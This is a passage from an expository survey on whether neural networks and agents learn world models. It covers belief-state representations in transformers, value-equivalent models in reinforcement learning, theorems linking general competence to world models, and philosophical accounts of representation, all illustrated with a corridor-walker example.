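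The network therefore separates histories that lead to the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues give the same explanation as for the corridor, that a distinction that doesn't matter now may matter for a later prediction. They found these belief states only when they combined the activations of all layers. The last layer only has to produce the next prediction, so some distinctions that matter only for later predictions can be lost before that layer.

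A network that carries forward only a running summary must keep such distinctions to predict perfectly. A transformer may not need to, because it can look back at the earlier tokens, so the experiments support a hypothesis rather than confirm a theorem. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses the beliefs to compute its predictions.

The regression recovers an observer's uncertainty about the hidden state, because the network's only information about that state comes from the letters. Simplex (2025), the research organisation where two of the authors work, stresses that the geometry comes from updating beliefs about the process that generated the data, not directly from the data or the process itself. Even the hidden states depend partly on how the process is described, since infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same strings. *Neural networks leverage nominally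 quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) used data that would require infinitely many states in an ordinary hidden process but only a few in a description borrowed from quantum theory. The networks' activations matched the compact description better than they matched an ordinary approximation. This suggests that networks find a compact way to summarise the past for prediction, which need not resemble the mechanism that produced the data.

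The same kind of uncertainty appears in a general-purpose language model. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 a thousand numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100, and then changed the mean to 700. The model's predictions quickly centred on 700, but also spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The source's standard deviation stayed at 100, so the extra spread reflected uncertainty about the source.

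The evidence from ordinary-looking text is weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026), a language model wrote about 100 million tokens while the experimenter pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. Linear regression on its best layer recovered an ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49, and picked the correct direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer. But a control network, trained on text in which the directions jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore seems to come from recognising the current direction in the text, and only a little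 from learning how the directions follow one another.

The design of a network also affects the beliefs it represents. Bayes' rule processes observations one at a time, but the attention step of a transformer adds up separate contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) that the activations just after this step form a different fractal from the ideal observer's. They predicted this fractal's shape by restricting Bayes' rule to add up contributions in the same way. The next stage of the network brings the activations close to the ideal pattern.

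Networks may even leave out information that would improve their predictions. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent hidden processes into a single stream of tokens. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each process vary in a total of only 10. Both allow perfect prediction, and the trained network used about 11 dimensions. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the beliefs about the five processes, so keeping them separate loses information. The networks still used about 10 dimensions early in training and added more only later. When few tokens were random, they stayed at about 10 throughout.

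### Models for choosing actions

A system that chooses actions can often leave out more than a predictor can, because it needs only the predictions that affect its choices. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state under a policy is the total reward that an agent following the policy would collect from there on average, with later rewards counting for less. Many planning programs calculate values by repeating a step called a Bellman update. It starts with any function v that assigns a number to each state, and replaces v(s) with

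Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) ]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy π picks action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the expected reward. The transition model gives p(s′|s, a), the probability that the next state is s′. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1.

Suppose the walker earns a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5, where the walk ends, and γ is 0.9. The policy is "always step right", and v starts at 0 everywhere. The first update raises the value of cell 4 to 1, the second raises cell 3 to 0.9, the third raises cell 2 to 0.81, and the fourth raises cell 1 to 0.729, after which the values stop changing.

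Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model only has to get certain Bellman updates right. Given a set of policies and a set of functions v, they call a model value equivalent to the environment if both give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets, whatever else the model gets wrong.

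The corridor could also contain a lamp that switches between on and off at every moment without affecting the walker's movements or rewards. A complete state would then consist of a cell and a lamp setting, making ten states instead of five. If v depends only on the cell, the sum over next states adds the probabilities of the lamp being on and off. These always total 1, so the lamp does not affect the result. A model without the lamp is therefore value equivalent for such functions and for policies that ignore the lamp.

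Engineers commonly fit transition models by maximum likelihood instead, choosing the model that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. Under this method, the lamp matters no less than the walker's position. Suppose the floor is slippery again, so that each step succeeds with probability 0.9, and the model is so small that it can get either the lamp or the floor right but must treat the other as a coin toss. Treating the lamp as a coin toss loses 1 bit of predictive accuracy per step, while treating the floor as one loses only about 0.53 bits. Engineers using maximum likelihood would therefore choose the model that gets the lamp right.

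This can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the walker can also ring a bell in cell 4, which gives a reward of 0.95 and ends the walk. Trying to reach cell 5 from there has a value of about 0.99, but a model that treats the floor as a coin toss estimates it at 0.91, so a planner using that model would ring the bell. A value-equivalent model of the same size can leave out the lamp and represent the floor accurately, so a planner using it would correctly step right.

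Grimm and colleagues proved that maximum likelihood training can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available. They also compared it with training for value equivalence on three standard tasks: moving through four connected rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a cart. Training for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially for the models with the least capacity.

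A value-equivalent model can leave out less as the sets of policies and functions grow. For example, if a function is 1 in one state and 0 in all others, and a policy always picks the same action, the Bellman update equals the reward plus γ times the probability of moving to that state, so the model must get this probability right. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment, including the lamp, is value-equivalent.

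Most of those functions are not the value function of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) only requires a model to give the correct value function for each policy in a set. Several models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy, and a policy that is optimal in any of these models is also optimal in the environment. This guarantee still holds when the set contains all deterministic policies and no others. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state. Grimm and colleagues argue that the game-playing program MuZero learns its model in roughly this way.

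The faulty model from earlier, in which a step left from cell 3 ends in cell 1 instead of cell 2, can pass this test. It does so in the original corridor, without the lamp, the bell or the slippery floor, when the only reward is for reaching cell 5. If a deterministic policy steps left from cell 3, the walker can never reach cell 5 from cells 1, 2 or 3, so the policy earns nothing from those cells in either the corridor or the model. The faulty step never occurs under a policy that does anything else in cell 3. The model therefore gives the correct value for every deterministic policy.

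Proper value equivalence also allows a model to be wrong about the lamp, as long as the policies in the set ignore it. The value of "step right only when the lamp is on" depends on how the lamp behaves, but this policy is never better than always stepping right. Excluding it from the set therefore doesn't make the best policy the planner can find any worse.

### The price of leaving things out

A model cut down to one set of tasks can fail on another. Suppose the walker now earns the reward for reaching cell 5 only if the lamp is on when it arrives. If the floor isn't slippery, the trip from cell 1 takes four moves, after which the lamp is in the same setting as at the start, so a walker that starts with the lamp off should wait one moment before setting out. A planner whose model has no lamp can't work this out, even if given the new reward rule, because it can't predict when the lamp will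 be on. Someone would first have to collect data on the lamp and extend the model. A model that already included the lamp could be used for the new task at once.

A model that leaves out too much can also fail on its original task. Grimm and colleagues show that removing a single deterministic policy from the set can cause this. If that policy is the only optimal one, a model that meets the remaining conditions may give it too low a value, and the planner will then choose a worse policy.

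Conversely, adding tasks can rule out errors that a single task allows. Suppose the walker earns its reward for reaching cell 2 instead of cell 5, and its policy is to step left from cell 3 and stay in cell 1. Starting from cell 3, this policy is worth 1 in the corridor but 0 in the faulty model, where the step left puts the walker in cell 1 and it stays there. A model that gives correct values for both tasks can't contain this fault.

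## Does general competence force an agent to model its environment?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that intelligent machines need detailed world models. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", he argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that senses its surroundings at every moment doesn't have to consult an internal copy of them. For example, a walker in the corridor can reach cell 5 from anywhere by stepping right until it feels the end wall, without knowing which cell it is in or how slippery the floor is.

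Brooks drew on experience with robots. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a vehicle meant to follow a paved road by camera. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and plan a path along it, but the models were often badly wrong. Two teams succeeded with programs that only picked out the road in each image and steered to stay on it.

Brooks noted that critics often accused him of advocating no representation at all. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study that shares its title with his paper, quotes that remark and his narrower complaint about the assumption that a machine needs an objective model whose parts correspond one-to-one with things in the world. His examples show that a machine can do some things well without such a model. They don't show whether it could do everything well that way, and several theorems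 bear on that question.

### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these theorems, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), predates Brooks's paper by two decades. According to the theorem, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. Conant and Ashby thought this applied to the brain too.

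In their set-up, an event s in the system and a response r by the regulator together determine an outcome z. For example, s could be the weather, r a heater's setting, and z the room's temperature. The regulator succeeds if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, which means roughly that they vary as little as possible.

An optimal regulator always produces the same temperature in a given kind of weather. If it used two settings that led to different temperatures in that weather, it could make the outcomes less varied by always picking the one that leads to the more common temperature. It may still use several settings that lead to the same temperature, but the simplest optimal regulator uses only one. Its setting is then a function of the weather, r = h(s), which is why Conant and Ashby call it a model.

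But h may ignore the weather completely. If shutting the window keeps the room at 20 degrees whatever happens outside, a regulator that always shuts the window is optimal and about as simple as possible, yet nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, remark that "some imagination is needed" to get the popular reading from the theorem. Even when h does depend on the weather, it is a rule for choosing actions and doesn't predict how the weather will change.

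The premises also rarely fit learned systems, since a trained network is seldom exactly optimal and almost never the simplest system that could do its job. Conant and Ashby accept that a needlessly complex regulator can be optimal without being a model. Their measure of success is also odd, since a heater that kept the room at a constant 60 degrees would get a perfect score even if that was the wrong temperature.

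### Adapting when the environment changes

Richens and Everitt replaced perfect regulation with a more demanding kind of competence, which is making good decisions after the environment has changed. They describe an environment as a set of variables, each with its own probabilities, linked by causal arrows. A change directly alters one or more variables. The agent knows which change has happened and makes a single decision. Its regret δ is the average benefit it loses compared with the best possible decision.

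One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. In a simplified version, the doctor knows that fever and infection tend to occur together and uses fever to decide who needs antibiotics. In the new ward, every patient has taken a drug that removes fever. If infection causes fever, a normal temperature no longer shows that a patient is free of infection. If fever instead makes people more prone to infection, the drug lowers their risk. Records from the old ward could fit both accounts, so a doctor who reliably decides well in both wards must know more than the correlation.

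Richens and Everitt proved more generally that, for almost all decision problems of this kind, the optimal decisions under every mixture of changes are enough to reconstruct the causal arrows and probabilities of everything that affects the benefit. Their method applies two changes with varying odds and finds the odds at which the agent's decision flips, which determine the unknown probabilities. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are roughly proportional to it, and weak causal links may be missing.

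The theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment, which is a demanding condition. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment in ways that affect the benefit. This assumption suits diagnosis and classification, but it excludes the corridor, where each step changes the walker's position.

### Reading a transition model off an agent's choices

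Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that act over many steps, keeping the environment fixed and varying the goals. They defined a world model as a transition model, which gives the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They therefore asked how accurately an agent's behaviour determines P.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. They also assume that the agent sees the current state and never chooses its actions at random. The slippery corridor meets the conditions on the environment if a step into an end wall leaves the walker where it is.

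The simplest goals require some state or action to occur now, at the next moment, or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is its depth n. A goal can also offer alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. The failure rate δ measures the agent's competence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible chance is 0.8 and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed with probability 0.6 or more.

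Suppose we want to find the probability P that a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. It is 0.9, but we don't know that. We pick a number k and give the walker an either-or goal:

- stay put now, and then succeed in at most k of 25 attempts to step right from cell 2; or
- step left now, and then succeed in more than k of 25 such attempts.

The walker's first move shows which alternative it is pursuing. After that, it can always return to cell 2 for another attempt, and it can't influence whether an attempt succeeds. The number of successes X therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 25 tosses of a biased coin. A walker that stays has at best a chance of Pr(X ≤ k), and one that steps left has at best Pr(X > k), so an optimal walker picks the move with the larger chance.

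We repeat the question with larger and larger k. For small k the walker steps left, because more than k successes are very likely. At k = 22 it still steps left, since the chance of more than 22 successes is about 0.54. At k = 23 it stays, since the chance of at most 23 is about 0.73. Dividing the switching point by the number of attempts estimates the chance of success as 23/25 = 0.92. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces a complete transition model. The procedure uses only the walker's first moves, so we don't need to examine its internals or watch it finish a task.

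Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one for making the step and one for where it leads. With the first move, 25 attempts therefore need a depth of 51. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.1 when P is 0.5, and at most 0.06 when P is 0.9. When P is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.02, which is twice the probability. In that case the most likely result of 25 attempts is no successes, so the walker prefers "at most k" for every k, just as it would if the transition were impossible. An agent can therefore excel at fairly long tasks without its choices on these goals showing that a rare event can happen, however much damage the event might do.

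With a higher failure rate, the agent may switch too early or too late. At δ = 0.5, the error limit for P = 0.5 rises from 0.1 to about 0.14. Greater depth compensates for this. If an agent with δ = 0.99 achieves at least a hundredth of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 5,001, the error is still at most 0.1.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. As with value equivalence, the range of tasks determines what a model can leave out. If no goal involves the lamp in the corridor, we can't learn anything about the lamp from the walker's choices. When goals can involve any state, it is much harder to distinguish a useful model from an accurate one.

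Transition models that make the same predictions can still represent different causes. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always come on together. A transition model can predict both without specifying whether the lamp triggers the buzzer or the buzzer triggers the lamp, and that is enough for any goal in the unchanged environment. But an agent needs to know which triggers which to predict whether the buzzer will still sound after someone disconnects the lamp. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

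### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is useless at n = 1, and a second theorem shows that a better proof could not fix this. Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if it only pursues goals that must be met immediately after its first action. They proved that even a perfect myopic agent's choices place no limits on the transition probabilities.

A myopic agent only has to know which action is best. For example, a walker in cell 2 that is trying to be in cell 3 at the next moment should step right, whether the step succeeds with probability 0.9 or 0.4, because no other move could work. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

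This is compatible with Brooks's argument. A vehicle that corrects its steering from one image to the next is close to the myopic case. A distant goal doesn't necessarily require a model either, since the walker can step right until it feels the wall. The first theorem depends on goals that are both long and varied, especially ones that make the agent compare uncertain courses of action.

### A test on agents with known models

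Richens and colleagues tested a simplified extraction method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random walks of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. With goals of a maximum depth of 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The extraction still worked well on average, and its error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging, since real agents will probably fail on some goals too.

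But these agents had explicit world models from the start. Each one estimated transition probabilities from its random walk and planned with them. The extraction method used only their choices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would develop one. For the least experienced agents, raising the maximum depth from 10 to 600 only reduced the average error from 0.171 to 0.155, which suggests that the method also recovers an agent's mistakes.

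### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem's assumptions exclude most realistic settings. A robot that can break a vase or permanently run out of power can't return to every earlier state, so it can't make the repeated attempts that the extraction relies on. If the corridor floor gradually dries, there is no single P to recover.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two other assumptions. The first was that the agent never chooses at random. Without it, the theorem still holds, but with a looser bound and only if δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because a walker in the corridor that tosses a coin to choose between "at most k" and "more than k" gets at least half of the best possible success rate while knowing nothing about the floor.

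Cifuentes also simplified the goals for agents that don't randomise. Each goal needs only two sequences, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, whereas the either-or goal with 25 attempts covers more than 33 million possible orders of success and failure. If P is 0.9, an optimal walker prefers 21 successes in a row to a single failure, but prefers the failure to 22 successes. These two choices place P between about 0.897 and 0.901. As the depth n grows, the error shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n.

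The other assumption was that the agent sees the current state. Richens and colleagues had left open what an agent would need to learn without seeing it, and Cifuentes found that their conclusion still holds even if all states look the same. A walker that cannot see which cell it is in can satisfy the either-or goal by moving at random after its first move, because the goal has no time limit and the walker will eventually step right from cell 2 often enough. It only has to choose the first move well, and that choice must reflect P.

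Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive and attributes it to wording the goals in terms of the true states, which lets the walker achieve a goal without finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the walker observes, and every state looked the same, we could learn nothing about P from its choices. Cifuentes leaves open how much of P we could recover in less extreme cases. A time penalty might also overturn the result, since wandering at random would no longer be optimal.

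### What does it mean to contain a model?

An agent's choices can determine a transition model even if no part of the agent stores one. A walker could find its moves in a huge printed table with an entry for every goal and history. If the entries are good enough, the extraction works on this walker as well as on any other. The entries for k = 22 and k = 23 differ, and from this we can work out how slippery the floor is. But no entry gives the probability of slipping, and the walker doesn't use that probability when it looks up a move.

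Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows. So "contain" in their title has a weaker meaning than it would for Ha and Schmidhuber's agent, which had a separate network for predicting the next frame.

The result from Richens and colleagues is still stronger than the classic theorems about rational choice, such as Leonard Savage's. Those theorems show that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it had particular beliefs and desires, but the beliefs needn't be true. Richens and colleagues assume the agent succeeds in its actual environment, so the model they recover has to be approximately right about that environment.

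They also argue that the activations of any sufficiently capable network must encode a world model, because the activations determine its actions. This seems hasty if it means that the activations for any one goal contain the model, since those activations only have to determine the next action. The information about P lies in how the network's choices vary across many values of k, and it could be spread over the weights without any activation that represents P. To find out whether a network computes an estimate of P and relies on it, we would have to examine its activations and intervene on them.

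According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no physical system could store a separate answer for each. An agent that handles them all has to compute its answers from something much smaller than a table, and a transition model is an obvious candidate. But this argument depends on very broad competence. The 25-attempt extraction needs fewer than 2,000 first moves to recover every transition probability in the five-cell corridor, and a table of that size is easy to store.

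## When does an internal state count as representing something?

In a network trained on walks in the corridor, an activation that always equals the cell number seems to represent the cell. Many other numbers in the network probably vary with the cell too, but few of them seem to represent it. Theories of representation are attempts to state what representation requires beyond this kind of correlation.

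Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal state that does the representing, from its content, what that state represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers who study the insides of networks often use "feature" for both, so it may mean a curve in a picture or the neuron that responds to curves. A theory of representation has to explain both which states are vehicles and what gives them their content.

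### Carrying information

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. The usual measure is mutual information:

I(R; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | R)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits, and H(Z | R) is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. Over a long walk in the corridor, the uncertainty about the walker's cell is about 2.3 bits. Knowing an activation that is 1 in the two end cells and 0 in the middle ones reduces the uncertainty to about 1.4 bits, so it carries about 0.9 bits of information about the cell. An activation equal to the cell number carries all 2.3 bits.

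Most theories require a state to carry information about what it represents, but this is not enough. Mutual information is symmetric, like resemblance, so it can't explain why a state represents a thing but the thing usually doesn't represent the state. If carrying information were enough, a state would also have too many contents. The cell-number activation carries the same information about the walker's position, its distance from the far wall and the tally of steps in the record. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, give an example from the visual cortex. A neuron that responds to a bright patch next to a dark one carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of surface texture.

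Error is a more serious problem. Someone who puts on glasses that flip her view left to right will at first reach to the left for things on her right. Her visual system seems to misrepresent where those things are. But as Baker and colleagues point out, her visual states carry as much information about locations as anyone else's.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of this difficulty in 1984, which he called the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs cause a certain state in an animal's brain, and a fox in poor light sometimes causes it too. We would like to say that the state means "dog" and the animal mistook a fox for a dog. But the state also carries information about whether a dog or a fox is present, and if its content is "dog or fox", the animal made no mistake. We can explain away any other error by adding its cause to the content.

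One response is to say that a state represents only what causes it under normal conditions, such as good light and a clear view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains why this isn't enough. Even in good light, a dog causes the state by way of an image on the retina, so the state could still mean "retinal image of a dog". It could also mean "dog in good light". According to the entry, there is no commonly accepted way to separate the causes that determine what a state represents from its other causes.

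The same problem arises for networks. Suppose that after very long walks, the activation in the corridor network sometimes reads 4 when the walker is in cell 3. We can call this an error only if we can explain why the activation means "cell 4" rather than "cell 4, or cell 3 after a very long walk".

### Exploiting a match in structure

Frank Ramsey described beliefs as maps by which we steer, a remark from 1931 that Artiga (2026) takes as the starting point for a family of theories based on structure. In a map, the relations among the points matter as well as what each point stands for. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines a structural correspondence as a function f that assigns an outside thing to each internal state, such that

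V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

for every pair of internal states vᵢ and vⱼ. V is a relation among the internal states, and H is a relation among the outside things. In the corridor network, the internal states could be the activation's five values, V could be "differs by exactly 1", and H could be "is next to".

Correspondences of this kind are easy to find, as Newman's objection showed. Shea gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. We can define a relation among the three calls that matches this order, but the monkeys don't use it. Each call is informative because it goes with a particular predator, and a monkey that hears one responds to it without comparing it with the others.

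Shea therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. It can do so only if its processing is systematically sensitive to the relation V, and if the outside things and their relation H matter to its tasks. It actually exploits the correspondence if the correspondence helps to explain how it performs those tasks.

The main example is the rat hippocampus, a brain area containing "place cells", neurons that are each most active when the rat is in a particular place. As the rat explores, cells for neighbouring places come to activate each other. Before the rat sets off for food, the cells can become active in sequence, as if the rat were already running. In several models of how rats plan, the rat chooses the sequence that takes the least time to complete and then follows the corresponding route. If these models are right, the rat finds short routes because activation passes quickly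 between cells that stand for nearby places, regardless of where those cells are in the brain tissue.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides the demand for exploitation into two questions, one of which is causal sensitivity, or whether the internal relation affects later processing. For example, the colours of neurons might happen to match some pattern in the environment, but they wouldn't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour.

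A match between a system's internal structure and an outside one is success-relevant if the system does better because of the match. Suppose the distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. The frog's brain may well be sensitive to the distances between its own patterns, but their match with the asteroids doesn't help the frog catch flies.

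We could test causal sensitivity in the corridor network by changing the activation from 3 to 5 and checking whether the network stops predicting steps to the right. We could test success relevance by gradually distorting the match between activation and cell and checking whether the predictions get worse.

Artiga argues that however we interpret structural representation, it is unclear whether it can serve the theoretical purposes philosophers expect it to. Structural representation does at least improve on information alone as a criterion, because it rules out correspondences that make no difference to what a system does.

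### How training can determine what counts as success

To judge success relevance, we need to know what the system is supposed to achieve. A frog snaps at small black things that fly past. If it swallows a thrown pellet, we need a reason to call this a failure. For Shea, a behaviour succeeds when it produces the kind of outcome that led to its becoming established. Natural selection preserved the frog's snapping because it brought in food, so swallowing a pellet is a failure. Learning from feedback can establish a behaviour in the same way within an animal's lifetime.

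Williams applies this idea to language models. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching its training text, whether or not the text was true. If people usually write that bulls hate the colour red, a model that continues a sentence this way has succeeded. Developers often train the model further through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If these people prefer true answers, the sentence about bulls becomes a failure. On this account, the same internal match could contribute to success in one model but not in another because they were trained differently. The standard still depends on the quality of the feedback, since a rater who believes the story about bulls will reward it.

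This helps with the disjunction problem. If the corridor network's activation reads 4 when the walker is in cell 3, the network wrongly predicts that the walker can't take two more steps to the right. Training penalized such predictions, so we have a reason to call the reading an error instead of adding "cell 3 after a very long walk" to its content.

It helps less in deciding between the walker's position and a tally of steps. Williams proposes to separate rival contents by adjusting the network's activations to match one rival more closely, then the other, and comparing how much each change improves performance. This works only if the rivals differ in some cases, and in the corridor they never do. Suppose gusts of wind sometimes carried the walker back to cell 1, and the record marked each gust. The number of steps right minus steps left would soon differ from the walker's position, and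 we could run the test. But someone could still propose a tally that restarts after each gust, which would match the position again. The test can rule out a particular rival, but not every rival that someone might construct from the record. This leaves a serious question about whether models trained only on text represent anything beyond the text.

### Testing for use and for error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns three widely accepted conditions for representation into experiments on networks that process language. The experiments use probes, which are small classifiers or regressors trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations, and interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations to see what changes downstream.

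- Information: the activations carry information about the property. To test this, the researcher trains a probe and checks whether it is accurate on new inputs.
- Use: the network uses this information for its task. The researcher changes an activation so that probes become less certain about the property, and checks whether the output gets worse.
- Misrepresentation: the activation can be wrong about the property. The researcher changes the activation so that probes move towards the correct answer, and checks whether the output improves.

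For example, suppose someone trains the language model BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. BERT may be representing "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, we would change the activation until probes identify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the result supports the explanation.

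The intervention has to leave information about other properties unchanged. Suppose a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children", and we try to remove the information that "man" is singular. If we also scramble the information about which words belong together, the model may choose the wrong verb for that reason instead. Nobody can check every property or every possible probe, so Harding accepts that the tests are approximate and that representation comes in degrees.

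Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the third condition. On this account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman presents these conditions as sufficient but takes no position on whether they are necessary.

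Harding included misrepresentation as a criterion partly because it is supposed to explain failure, just as correct representation explains success. Yetman replies that neither explains anything without an account of how the system uses the representation. A traveller with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if she always holds it the wrong way round. A driver who uses only highways will do well with a map that shows the highways correctly and gets everything else wrong.

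These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but they don't show that something can be a representation without being capable of error. The highway map is a counterexample only because it is wrong about the side streets. The experimental test for misrepresentation can miss such errors. Correcting the side streets wouldn't help the driver, so the test would find no error for her task. In the faulty transition model, a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 1. Correcting this doesn't help a walker that is trying to reach cell 5, but it does help one that has to predict how long the walk back takes. The test therefore detects the errors that matter on the tool view. On the mirror view, errors that make no difference to the task also count, and finding them requires comparing the model directly with the corridor.

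Yetman also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a single task. Someone with a map of Toronto can use it to get from Union Station to the Eaton Centre or between any other two places in the city, and the claim that she has a map should explain why she can make all of these trips. The objection seems right for world models, whose main appeal is that one model could serve many tasks. To meet this objection, an experimenter could keep Harding's tests and repeat them on several tasks.

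### Present, usable or used

Much of the disagreement about whether a network "represents" something arises because researchers use the word differently. Baker and colleagues sort these uses into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At Level 2, the information must also be useful for the system's goals, in a form the system could plausibly use, or both. At Level 3, the state must actually influence later processing or behaviour.

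The visual system illustrates the difference between Levels 1 and 2. Signals from the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but extracting that information takes a lot of further processing. Later stages put it in a form that a simple weighted sum can read. Area MT of the monkey brain meets the Level 3 standard for the direction of motion, because stimulating it changes the monkey's decision about which way a field of dots is moving.

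Level 2 already allows for error. Suppose a brain area responds the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. By the standard of Level 1, it correctly represents "face or face-like object". If we assume its job is to help find other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake. But at Level 2 the researcher decides what the job is, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing at this level settles disagreements about it. Basing the choice on a history of selection or training is one way to make it less arbitrary.

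They don't consider the later levels more correct, since each suits different research. An engineer who wants to reuse a network for a new task may only need to know that the information is there in a convenient form. But anyone who claims that a network succeeds because of its world model is making a Level 3 claim. Even strong evidence at Level 3 may not settle what a state represents. Researchers have identified neural states that frogs use to detect prey, but still debate exactly what those states represent.

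### Four things that have to agree

Li and colleagues define world models in terms of a world, an observation of it, a network and a model. In the corridor example, the world w is a particular walk. An observation function α turns the walk into a record of moves. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the record into activations, and the rest, f₂, turns those into an output. The model is a set of possible values, here the numbers 1 to 5.

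There are two ways to get from the walk to one of these numbers. We can look at the corridor and note which cell the walker is in, which is a function φ of the walk. Or we can give the record to the network and read a number off its activations with a function g. The network contains a world model if both routes lead to the same number:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Both φ and g must be simple. Otherwise we could choose any g, define φ as whatever g produces, and find a world model in every network. Researchers often require g to be linear, that is, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. For φ, "simple" may just mean that a person can easily describe or compute it.

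Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. One is that the world model be "learned", meaning that no equally simple function of the input gives the same values. The corridor network fails this condition if g is linear and the model is the cell number, because the cell number is already a weighted sum of the moves in the input. Finding the cell number in the activations would therefore not show that the network had computed anything.

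By contrast, an activation that is 1 in cell 3 and 0 in every other cell would pass, because no weighted sum of the moves can match it. A single step right leads to cell 2, where the activation is still 0, so replacing any one "stay" with a step right would have to add nothing to a matching sum. Replacing two would then also add nothing, but two steps right lead to cell 3, where the activation is 1.

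A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens implies that, for a system with n variables, 2n + 1 consecutive measurements of a single quantity usually contain enough information to reconstruct the system's complete state. A network trained on such measurements may seem to have discovered the hidden variables when its input already contained a reconstruction of them.

A world model is "emergent" if no equally simple function of the network's output gives the model's values. We would expect a network trained to report the cell number to contain that number. The world model in the network that predicts moves is emergent, because the network's ideal output doesn't distinguish cells 2, 3 and 4.

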